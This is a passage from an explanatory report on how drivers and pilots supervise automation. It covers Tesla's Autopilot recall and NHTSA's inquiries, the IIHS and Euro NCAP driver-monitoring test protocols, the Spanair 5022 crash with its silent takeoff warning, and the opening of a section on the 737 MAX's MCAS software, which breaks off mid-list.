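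The suspension gave drivers a reason to avoid lockouts on future trips. Its weakness is that the IIHS volunteers quickly got better at stopping warnings before they escalated. Tesla could also give drivers a "strike" towards suspension for frequent warnings, which might catch some people who had learned to nudge the wheel. Larger text makes a reminder easier to see but doesn't stop a driver from dismissing it and looking down again.

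Cars with a cabin camera and recent computers received the update first. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### Doubts about the remedy

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened another, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction and five followed an inadvertent override.

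Twenty crashes in a little over four months show that the update had not eliminated the problem, but judging whether it had helped requires knowing how far the updated cars had travelled on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileages in its May 2024 letter.

At its research centre in Ohio, the regulator, NHTSA, compared cars without the update to updated cars whose cabin camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Any earlier warning from the update must therefore have depended on a clear camera view. NHTSA tested only the alert and did not report how drivers responded to it.

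NHTSA also found that owners of recalled cars had to switch on the one-pull setting themselves and a driver could change it while the car was moving. Tesla had already adjusted the extra monitoring that occurs after Autopilot starts. It had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

For each of the five changes, the letter asked how Tesla had validated the design, including whether it had evaluated the change with human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes the change would prevent. The letter also asked for every job title related to human factors (the study of how people interact with machines) since Autopilot's development began, and the number of employees in each role.

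These questions bear directly on whether anyone had tested the human safeguard, but the answers are not public. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA then gave the company until 28 August 2024 to answer the question about human factors (NHTSA, 2024).

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the letter showed that the recall had done little. In comments published by Fortune (2024), he accused Tesla of attempting the smallest remedy it could get away with. The test with the obscured camera gives his criticism some support, but only Tesla's confidential data could show how much the update changed drivers' behaviour. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still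 active as of October 2026.

### Camera monitoring in 2026

Tesla now uses the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes and head, in addition to the steering wheel sensors, according to Darth Sahara's *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This addresses the main weakness of torque sensing, because a camera can detect that a driver with a hand on the wheel is looking at her lap. However, the camera needs a clear view of the driver's face, and it cannot establish whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention to it.

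Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary in September 2026 about 43 videos that NBC News had collected. The videos appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, and 17 dated from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the camera was obstructed, when visibility was poor, or when drivers used sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection.

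NHTSA's 2024 test partly answers this for Autopilot after the recall, but not for hats, sunglasses or later software. The videos cannot show how common sleeping is among Tesla drivers, but if they are genuine, they suggest that the monitoring sometimes lets a sleeping driver continue long enough to be filmed. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but it has said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

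In March 2026, NHTSA began a separate engineering analysis of whether Full Self-Driving detects that fog, glare or dust has degraded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time to respond. NHTSA (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The Associated Press reports in *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars, and that Tesla told regulators newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

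Better monitoring of the driver would only partly solve this problem. If the cameras miss a hazard and the software does not detect that they are degraded, the car neither brakes nor alerts the driver. She then has to notice the danger herself, in conditions where she may also struggle to see.

The public record does not show which of the four test conditions Tesla tried before first releasing Autopilot or before sending out the recall update. After release, the IIHS study covered inattentive drivers with a working alert, but it measured their response to the reminder, not their ability to handle a hazard. The frontal crashes showed what could happen when inattentive drivers had no effective alert. No public test, from before or after release, compares how well attentive Autopilot drivers catch errors with the alerts working and with them switched off.

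## How IIHS and Euro NCAP test driver monitoring

Tesla's own test results are confidential, but two organisations that rate new cars for buyers, IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), have published detailed methods for testing driver monitoring. IIHS also ran the month-long study of Autopilot users. Neither organisation can stop a manufacturer from selling a car that does badly.

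IIHS announced its programme in January 2022. At the time, no system met all of its planned criteria, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Creates Safeguard Ratings for Partial Automation* (2022). The finished method, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), rates how well a car with a Level 2 system keeps its driver involved, not how well the car drives.

### Eight tests of the monitoring

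An IIHS employee drives at the speed limit, or at 45 mph on a test track, and does something the car ought to detect.

| Test | What the tester does | What the car must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Covers the driver-facing camera with black foil, then tries to switch the automation on | Stay off, or issue an alert within 5 seconds of switching on |
| 1b | Covers the camera with the automation already on | Issue an alert within 10 seconds |
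| 2a | Hides their face under cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap, then tries to switch the automation on | Stay off, or issue an alert within 5 seconds of switching on |
| 2b | Hides their face with the automation already on | Issue an alert within 10 seconds |
| 3 | Looks down at the centre of the steering wheel without moving their head | Issue an alert within 15 seconds |
| 4 | Lowers both head and eyes towards the same spot | Issue an alert within 15 seconds |
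| 5a | Watches the road but holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands | Issue an alert within 15 seconds |
| 5b | Does the same with a weight strapped to the steering wheel | Issue an alert within 15 seconds |

In the first four tests, the tester watches the road throughout, since the cheesecloth is thin enough to see through. These tests check whether the car detects that its view of the driver is blocked, which makes them a simple version of Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms". IIHS gives a car no credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head unless it passes both covered-camera tests and at least one of the hidden-face tests.

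Tests 3 and 4 are separate because a camera that tracks only head angle would miss a driver who lowers only her eyes. The foam-block test (5a) applies even to cars that allow hands-free driving, because IIHS wants the driver's hands to be available to grab the wheel.

Test 5b is for cars that sense the driver through the steering wheel. The tester straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the wheel. If the weight makes the automation switch off, the tester moves or lightens it until the automation stays on, to give it the best chance of fooling the sensor.

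Test 6 checks how the car responds when the driver ignores its alerts. The tester looks down, holds the block in both hands and does not respond for up to 35 seconds, while a colleague in the passenger seat watches the road. For a good rating, the car must issue an alert in two forms, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third form, such as a vibration or a tug on the seat belt, or begin an emergency slowdown. The limits for an acceptable rating are 15 and 30 seconds.

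IIHS separately rates the emergency procedure. The car should start slowing within 35 seconds, send an SOS message, and prevent the driver from using the automation again on that drive. The tester ends the test once the car has slowed by 10 mph, and IIHS asks the manufacturer about the SOS message and the lockout. For systems that work only on mapped roads, IIHS needs the manufacturer to verify all the results of Test 6.

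These time limits are long compared with how long the hazard was visible in the frontal crashes NHTSA timed in its Autopilot investigation, which was usually less than ten seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 990 feet in 15 seconds. If a driver looked down just as a hazard appeared, a car that took the full 15 seconds to alert the driver would usually hit the hazard before the alert. An alert this slow can help only by ending a long lapse before it leads to a crash.

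IIHS runs each of these tests three times and counts only the worst result. Between most trials the tester gets out, locks the car and restarts it. Even with this strict scoring, three trials will miss many occasional failures. A monitor that fails one time in ten has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of failing at least once in three trials.

### Demerits and the first ratings

The overall rating combines seven categories, and each adds demerits to a total.

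| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring (Tests 1–5) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Attention reminders (Test 6) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures (Test 6) | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Automated lane changes | 0 | – | – | 5 |
| Cruise control resuming after a stop | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Steering shared with the driver | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Seat belts and other safety features | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

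A system with up to 9 demerits is rated good overall, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and anything higher is poor. A system that doesn't monitor the driver at all, or never issues an alert, is automatically rated poor.

IIHS published its first results on 12 March 2024 in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, which covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable system was Teammate, on the Lexus LS. In Test 6, Teammate issued audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow down after 16.

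None of the 14 systems passed all the monitoring tests. Ford's two systems came closest. They issued alerts immediately when the tester covered the camera or hid their face, but neither detected that the tester's hands were full. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera or a hidden face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-facing camera. In Test 6, seven systems did not issue a two-part alert within 15 seconds. Two Genesis systems and one Lexus system took no emergency action when the tester kept ignoring the warnings.

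A system's overall rating is a poor guide to its driver monitoring. On IIHS's website, Ford's BlueCruise is rated acceptable for driver monitoring and good for reminders. In the demerit table, it has 73 demerit points and is poor overall, mostly because it failed the tests of safety features such as automatic emergency braking. General Motors' Super Cruise was poor for driver monitoring but had only 46 points, few enough for a marginal overall rating. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 had 50 points, one too many to be marginal. For driver monitoring alone, no system was good, two were acceptable, four marginal and eight poor.

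IIHS expected manufacturers to improve quickly, partly through software updates, but it does not seem to have rated any more systems since. In January 2026 its website still listed the same 14, including two Tesla systems with software older than the December 2023 recall. The ratings therefore don't show whether Tesla's systems would do better after the recall or with its later camera monitoring.

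The method has not changed either. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* still listed the March 2024 version in February 2026, and its *Future test programs and supplemental information* listed no draft replacement in June 2026. But IIHS plans to require driver attention systems for its Top Safety Pick+ award, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS to Add Risky Driving Detection Features to Top Safety Award Requirements* (2025).

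### What the IIHS tests leave out

The biggest omission is a driver who repeatedly looks away from the road and back. In Tests 3, 4 and 6, the tester looks down once and keeps looking down. A car that restarts its timer whenever the driver looks up could pass all three tests and still let someone read a phone for ten seconds at a time, with brief looks at the road in between. Vasquez's repeated glances in Tempe were closer to this pattern.

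The tester also looks only at the centre of the steering wheel and never closes their eyes, so the tests do not cover a driver who looks at a phone on the passenger seat or falls asleep.

The test conditions also favour the car. IIHS tests in dry weather and daylight, on flat, straight roads with clear lane markings. Testers do not wear sunglasses when the car has to track their eyes. The car has the latest software and no visible fault codes that might affect the test. These restrictions make results comparable between cars, but they exclude the situations in which a camera is most likely to lose sight of the driver.

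IIHS tests alert failure mainly by blocking the camera or hiding the driver's face. It does not mute the chime, switch off the display or simulate a software fault. The foil covers the camera completely, which is probably easier for a car to detect than a dirty lens. The tester also keeps watching the road in those tests, so IIHS never combines a blocked camera with a driver who has looked away. Test 5b comes closest, because the driver's hands are full and the weight may give the sensor a false reading, but the driver still watches the road.

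None of these tests includes a hazard, and the tester does not try to recover control. In terms of the earlier formula, IIHS measures part of d, the chance that an alert fires in time, but not r, the chance that an inattentive driver then recovers.

### How Euro NCAP defines inattention

Euro NCAP's driver monitoring tests cover repeated glances away from the road, phone use and sleep. Euro NCAP began using new protocols in January 2026 and revised several of them in July as version 1.2. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points in Euro NCAP's ratings, but driver monitoring is now worth 25.

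Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides these points between temporary states, which a driver can end by looking up, and states such as sleepiness, which take time to recover from.

| Driver state | Definition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 |
| Repeated short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, or another measure the manufacturer proposes | 5 |
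| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone | 5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or the effects of alcohol or drugs | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more | 2 |

The car has to detect distraction however the driver looks away. Euro NCAP calls head turns "owl" movements and shifts of gaze made mainly with the eyes "lizard" movements. In a third type, the driver leans, for example to reach into the passenger footwell. The phone may be anywhere from the driver's lap to in front of the windscreen, where she can hold it up and look at it with little eye movement.

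The Tempe crash shows how much these definitions could matter. Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, an average of 10.2 seconds in every 30. She must therefore have crossed the threshold for repeated short distraction at least once, and probably many times. Her last look away began about six seconds before impact. A monitor with the long-distraction limit would have sounded an alert about two to three seconds before impact, close to when Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded. One that used IIHS's full 15 seconds would not have reacted to that final look.

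Euro NCAP awards only part of the points for warnings, and also rewards cars that change their own behaviour when the driver is inattentive. The forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, and this adjustment must begin within one second of the driver looking away. At 80 km/h, a car travels only 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. But earlier braking does not depend on the driver hearing a chime and recovering in time, so it still works when r is zero.

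If the driver is unresponsive, the car must keep its lane and its distance from traffic while it slows to a stop or to less than 10 km/h. It must begin this response within five seconds of when a distinct warning starts.

Euro NCAP also sets rules for drivers whom the camera cannot see well. The monitoring must work by day and at night, including when the driver has clear glasses, a beard or a face mask. If the driver has dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe, heavy eyelash makeup or a hand on top of the wheel, the car only has to tell the driver within ten seconds that the monitoring is not working. In ordinary driving, a car that displays this message can keep its points even though it is not monitoring the driver.

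### What the laboratory measures and what the manufacturer declares

Most of Euro NCAP's evidence comes from the manufacturer, which submits a dossier at least two months before testing. The dossier describes the monitoring system, its warnings and its results with a range of drivers. A laboratory then makes spot checks following Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

In the distraction tests, the driver travels in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h, watches the road for four seconds and then looks at a specified place. Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the places the manufacturer claims to cover, excluding driving-related ones such as mirrors. The driver also wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. A long-distraction warning can be up to 0.2 seconds off its expected time, and a warning for repeated glances or phone use can be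 up to two seconds off.

For repeated glances, the test driver follows the manufacturer's dossier, which describes how the system adds them up. If two seconds of looking at the road resets the count, the driver looks back at the road for less than two seconds each time. This is a fair check of the manufacturer's claim, but it would not show whether real drivers often look back just long enough to reset the count.

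The laboratory also checks whether the car brakes or warns earlier when the driver is distracted. The car approaches a dummy vehicle, first with the test driver watching the road and then with the driver looking away. Up to eight of these checks cover different kinds of distraction. They are the only tests in either programme that combine driver monitoring with a hazard, but they do not measure when the driver responds.

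If the car fails one of these checks, Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer argue for a retest, whereas IIHS counts the first failure. If Euro NCAP accepts the argument, the laboratory repeats the check twice at the manufacturer's expense, and the car must pass both times.

The test driver closes their eyes for up to four seconds to imitate a microsleep and up to seven seconds to imitate sleep. To imitate an unresponsive driver, the test driver keeps their eyes shut for at least 13 seconds, or looks at their lap for at least 14, until the car has finished its emergency response.

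Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's dossier for drowsiness, which nobody can act out convincingly, and for impairment by alcohol or drugs. It reserves the right to investigate but does not require a laboratory test. Together, these two states are worth four points, only one fewer than phone use.

The laboratory routinely tests only one way of blocking the camera. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver grips the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds so that a hand blocks its view. The laboratory doesn't test blockage of cameras mounted elsewhere unless the manufacturer has said that some other obstruction disables them.

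The first version of the spot-check procedure, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), issued in March, listed only warning tests in its contents. By October, Euro NCAP had added tests of the car's interventions and tests in which driver monitoring is not working.

### Cars that steer themselves

Euro NCAP runs the spot checks for its star rating without lane centring or adaptive cruise control. It grades Level 2 driving separately, under its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026).

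This grade is the lower of two scores, each out of 100 points, for how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. A manufacturer therefore cannot raise the grade by improving the automation if the car scores lower on driver engagement. Euro NCAP also deducts points for names that contain words such as "auto" or "pilot", much as NHTSA objected to the name Autopilot.

Driver monitoring accounts for 25 of the 100 engagement points. A torque sensor, which measures only the turning force on the wheel, earns none of them. If a car scores less than half marks for driver monitoring or for sharing the steering with its driver, it also loses all 25 driver monitoring points in its star rating. A car that still relied on a torque sensor, as the 2020 Tesla Model 3 did, would therefore lose points in both its engagement score and its star rating.

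If the driver monitoring stops working, perhaps because something covers the camera, the automation must switch off within ten seconds and stay off until the monitoring recovers. This is sensible if the driver is attentive, but it could be dangerous if the car hands control to someone who isn't watching the road. IIHS criticised two systems for similar behaviour, because they switched off without an alert when a safety feature was disengaged. Euro NCAP offers points for a sound or vibration when the car reduces its assistance, but it has no test in which the monitoring fails while the driver is looking away.

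A manufacturer may also delay distraction warnings while the car is steering itself. A warning that would come after 3 seconds in manual driving can come after 4.5, as long as the normal timing returns in at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic. This loosens monitoring, although research on complacency suggests that people who supervise automation need closer monitoring than people who drive for themselves. The delay has some logic, since a car that holds its lane is less likely to drift off the road during a long glance.

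Separate tests check whether the car detects problems with its driving sensors. The laboratory covers each radar, camera or lidar in turn, both before starting the car and while it is moving. It also covers half the view of a camera or lidar. To score, the automation must switch off within two minutes of a sensor becoming blocked, unless the car is shown to perform as well without that sensor. A visual warning within five minutes earns a further two points. The laboratory runs this test at low speed, but the two-minute limit is generous, since a car at 120 km/h travels four kilometres in that time. The test addresses the same kind of failure as NHTSA's inquiry into fog and glare on Tesla's cameras.

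### False alerts

The IIHS demerit system does not penalise false alerts, so a monitor that sounded an alarm every few seconds, whatever the driver was doing, would pass every IIHS test that requires a timely alert. Euro NCAP tries to limit false alerts because drivers who find the monitoring annoying will ignore it or turn it off.

A stricter criterion means fewer false alarms but more misses, as it does for human observers in vigilance experiments. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests what balance manufacturers might aim for.

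| Driver state | Share detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction unrelated to driving | 80% | One in 20 hours |
| Repeated short distraction | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Phone use | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | One in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | One in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | One in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | One in 1,000 hours |

Euro NCAP stresses that these figures are indicative and "NOT a pass criteria", but they are still modest. If d is 0.6 for a driver on her phone and r is 0.8, as in the earlier invented example, she would catch 48 percent of the errors that happen while she is inattentive. For a drowsy driver, with d at 0.4 and the same r, the figure would be 32 percent, though her r would probably be lower than 0.8.

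False alerts are especially hard to avoid when the driver state being detected is rare. Suppose a driver falls asleep at the wheel once in 1,000 hours. At the suggested rates, the car would issue an average of 0.4 correct sleep alerts and five false ones in that time, so more than nine in ten would be wrong. A manufacturer could reduce the false alerts by requiring stronger evidence of sleep, but the car would then miss more sleeping drivers.

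The guidance also recommends too little driving to verify how rare the rarest errors are. It suggests 30 to 100 hours by day and the same at night. To be 95 percent confident that false alerts for an unresponsive driver occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of driving without such an alert.

The definition of a false alert is also narrow, covering only alerts that do not fit the manufacturer's own definition of distraction, such as a warning after two seconds from a system meant to wait for three. A driver who spends four seconds looking for a street number might find the warning just as irritating, but it would count as correct. Euro NCAP partly allows for this by giving no points for warnings about long looks at mirrors and instruments, only for earlier braking or stronger lane support.

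The July 2026 procedure includes a drive on public roads, during which the test driver notes irrelevant warnings. If these warnings are a serious problem, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw points for the feature responsible. This gives manufacturers a reason to make alerts less frequent. Euro NCAP has no comparable on-road check for alerts that should have sounded but did not.

Other Euro NCAP rules are meant to keep the monitoring on without making it intolerable. It must be on at the start of every journey, a single quick button press must not turn it off, and drivers cannot adjust its sensitivity. But if the car also intervenes by itself, the manufacturer may suppress further distraction warnings for the whole journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. One quick response, like the IIHS volunteers' nudge of the wheel, could then stop the distraction warnings until the next trip,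 although the car would still have to brake or warn of a collision earlier when the driver looked away.

### Acting inattentive

Both programmes use drivers who pretend to be inattentive. They know when they will look away, where they will look and what the car should do. Euro NCAP allows them at most 0.48 seconds to turn the head and 0.16 seconds to move the eyes.

Scripted glances are a sensible way to test a camera because the laboratory can repeat the same glance in different cars, and nobody has to be truly distracted at 80 km/h. The suggested detection rates for distraction also come from short, scripted recordings. Manufacturers measure false alerts in ordinary driving, which is more realistic, but those recordings don't show how much natural distraction the system missed unless someone also checks them for it.

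Real inattention may be harder to detect than the scripted inattention in these tests. Neither programme tests whether a monitor can detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. The scripts also don't account for people adapting to a monitor over weeks, as the Autopilot volunteers did.

A tester who is acting inattentive also cannot show how well an inattentive person recovers, because the tester already knows that an alert is coming and what it means. Measuring recovery would require ordinary drivers who are absorbed in something else when a hazard appears.

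IIHS tested cars that were already on sale, and Euro NCAP's protocols do not require manufacturers to wait for a result before selling a car. Both programmes have tested attentive drivers with blocked monitoring, and drivers pretending to be inattentive with working alerts, but they assessed only how the car responded. They only marginally test an inattentive driver with a failed alert, when IIHS straps a weight to the steering wheel or a Euro NCAP driver looks away while wearing dark sunglasses. Manufacturers may have tested real drivers in any of the four combinations of driver attention and alert function before release, but neither programme requires them to publish the results.

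## Airliner crews: a silent takeoff warning and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has two trained pilots who check each other's work against written lists, and a regulator must approve the design before the plane carries passengers. These protections failed in Madrid in 2008, when a crew forgot to extend the wing flaps and slats for takeoff and the warning for that mistake did not sound. They failed again in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots received several alerts at once, none of which identified the fault.

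### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed seconds after taking off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable panels on the back and front edges of the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's civil aviation accident investigators (CIAIAC), describes how an interrupted departure led to the mistake.

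The aircraft first taxied out with its flaps at 11 degrees. The crew returned to the stand because an air temperature probe on the fuselage was reading far too high, eventually 104 °C. Mechanics confirmed that the probe's heater was on, although it should only operate in flight. Spanair's list of equipment that could be out of order allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater if no icing was forecast, so the mechanics pulled a circuit breaker to cut the heater's power and released the aircraft. It taxied out again at 14:14 with its flaps at zero.

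The crew then missed several chances to notice.

| Stage | How the crew should have caught the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| After engine start | Set the flaps and slats | The voice recorder captured no request for flaps |
| "After Start" checklist | Confirm the flaps and slats, the last item | The captain interrupted to have the first officer request permission to taxi |
| "Taxi" checklist | Check them again in the takeoff briefing | The recorder captured no reply to this item |
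| "Takeoff Imminent" checklist | Look at the flap and slat indicators | The first officer recited the expected values, and neither pilot properly checked the instruments |

The pilots were busy rather than bored. They were running late, the cabin was hot, and they chatted with a third person in the cockpit while taxiing. The first officer was preoccupied with whether the automatic throttle would work. The CIAIAC thought that when he read out the final checks, he might have seen what he expected to see. Colleagues described the captain as meticulous and said he made a point of asking for flaps.

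Procedural mistakes are common even on normal flights. The CIAIAC cites cockpit audits that found an average of 1.85 deviations per flight. A series of checks should still catch most of these mistakes, but only if the checks fail independently. In Madrid, the same hurry and the same expectation affected every check and both pilots. Uber put a second person back in its test cars after the Tempe crash, but a second person is less useful when the same problem distracts both people.

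### How the takeoff warning worked

The MD-82 had a takeoff warning system designed to catch this mistake. It sounded a series of tones and a synthetic voice naming the problem if the aircraft was on the ground, both throttles were forward, and a takeoff setting was wrong. Wrong settings included retracted slats, a parking brake left on, and flaps that did not match the angle the crew had entered for takeoff.

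The crew began advancing the throttles a minute before the nose wheel left the ground. A warning early in that minute would have given them time to stop, but the voice recorder captured none.

The system depended on switches in the nose landing gear that closed when the aircraft's weight compressed the leg. These switches powered a group of relays (electrically operated switches). One relay, R2-5, enabled the takeoff warning on the ground and disabled it in flight. Through separate contacts, it also turned off the temperature probe's heater on the ground.

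The hot probe therefore looks like a missed clue. If the relay had wrongly switched to its in-flight position, it would have turned on the heater and silenced the takeoff warning. Between 2000 and 2008, Boeing, which had taken over the MD-82's original manufacturer, heard of six cases in which a hot probe accompanied a failed test of the takeoff warning. Replacing the R2-5 relay solved four of them, and airlines fixed a failed warning the same way in another 13 cases.

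However, the CIAIAC could not establish that this happened in Madrid, and it never reliably determined why the warning was silent. The relay's heater contacts had fused at some point, which could explain the hot probe, but tests showed that fused contacts in one section left the others working. Other systems on the same circuit had also worked normally on the ground.

A broken wire or a faulty throttle switch could also have silenced the warning without any sign in the cockpit. Investigators used the voice recording to rule out a loss of power, which could have had the same effect. Just before the crash, a different alert called out "stall" with an echo, because two voice modules were working slightly out of step. One of them shared its power supply with the takeoff warning, so the supply must have been working.

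The cause was much easier to find in an incident on Lanzarote in June 2007, when an MD-83 took off with its flaps and slats retracted. It rolled violently from side to side, at times to almost 60 degrees, before it gained enough speed to recover. According to CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2022), a circuit breaker had been open since maintenance the night before, which left the takeoff warning in flight mode. The crew said they had trouble finding the open breaker because the white band that marks a tripped breaker had turned greyish with use.

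### A test once a day

Spanair required its pilots to test the takeoff warning only before the first flight of the day. The accident happened on the aircraft's second flight that day.

If the warning has a small chance p of failing on each flight and stays broken until someone tests it, then with one test a day, the chance that it is already broken before the fourth flight is about 3p, because it could have failed on any of the first three. Pilots who test it before every flight will find those earlier failures, but not one that occurs between the test and takeoff. They may also miss an intermittent fault that disappears during the test.

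The risk was already well known. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed in Detroit after its crew took off with the flaps and slats retracted. The takeoff warning did not sound because it had no electrical power. The next month, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, sent airlines a telex recommending that they test the warning before every flight.

All the US airlines flying the type had adopted the recommendation by the time of the Detroit accident report, but it was not compulsory. The manufacturer's manual called for a test before the first flight of the day and on "through flights", a term it did not define until 2009. After the Madrid crash, the CIAIAC studied five other European airlines and found that three tested the warning before every flight.

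The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had originally certified this generation of takeoff warnings as a back-up for the crew. This made them "non-essential", so manufacturers did not have to analyse their reliability. But airlines were not allowed to dispatch an MD-80 series aircraft with a broken takeoff warning. The CIAIAC considered this inconsistent, because the system could fail without any indication that it was broken.

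An FAA study after the Detroit crash counted 12 earlier accidents or major incidents worldwide, between 1958 and 1987, in which crews had tried to take off with the wrong settings. Six involved flaps or slats. This record weakens the case for accepting a less reliable back-up on the grounds that crews almost never need it. The study recommended a light to show when the takeoff warning had no power, which is another of Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms". In 1993, the FAA issued guidance that treated takeoff warnings as essential equipment, but regulators did not apply it to older designs such as the MD-82's.

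A working warning can catch these mistakes. In NASA's database of voluntary safety reports, the CIAIAC found 51 cases involving takeoff warnings, 27 of which were attempts to take off with the wrong settings. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often the warning succeeds, because crews who crash without a warning do not submit them. In one near miss in the database, a Boeing 737 crew took off without flaps after a tripped breaker silenced the warning. At about 100 feet, a stall alert made the first officer realise the flaps were retracted, and he extended them.

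The Madrid crew also received a stall alert, a warning that the wings are losing lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Four seconds after the nose wheel left the ground, the control columns shook and the synthetic voice sounded. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice. The aircraft climbed no higher than 40 feet and hit the ground ten seconds after the alert began. The pilots' training had not covered stalls on takeoff, and the rules did not require it to.

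### What changed after Madrid

In October 2008, the European Aviation Safety Agency required EU airlines to test the takeoff warning on the MD-80 and related aircraft before starting the engines for each flight. A week later, the FAA repeated the 1987 recommendation in a safety alert, but US airlines did not have to follow it. The CIAIAC preferred the European approach and asked the FAA to make the test mandatory.

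Spanair began requiring the test before every flight and a full set of pre-start checks after any maintenance. It also required the captain to check and acknowledge each of the final items as the first officer read it. In 2009, Boeing added a warning to the MD-80 manual that a stall alert at takeoff could mean the flaps or slats were wrongly set.

In July 2009, a Spanair crew noticed a hot probe while taxiing, remembered the accident and ran the new test of the takeoff warning, which failed. They checked that the aircraft was correctly configured and flew to Barcelona anyway. Mechanics there could not reproduce the fault, but they replaced the relay and the high temperature readings stopped.

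Even with more frequent tests, the warning can still fail just before takeoff. The CIAIAC therefore recommended that regulators require future takeoff warnings either to keep working after any single failure or to alert the crew clearly when they stop working.

COPAC, the professional college of Spanish airline pilots, argued in its *Revisión Independiente* (2012) that the CIAIAC's report invited mistaken conclusions and did not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation. COPAC has a stake in how investigators judge pilots, but the CIAIAC's evidence also supports looking well beyond this crew's mistakes.

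### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s, and on each flight a faulty sensor reading had triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports.

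Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps fully retracted.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS. With a working sensor, the reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position. A sensor stuck at a high reading prevented this. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement using electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

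The pilots could stop this cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disabled the electric trim switches, so they then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". A major hazard had to be unlikely, and its expected effects included reduced control or extra work for the crew. The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

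It depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without needing a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

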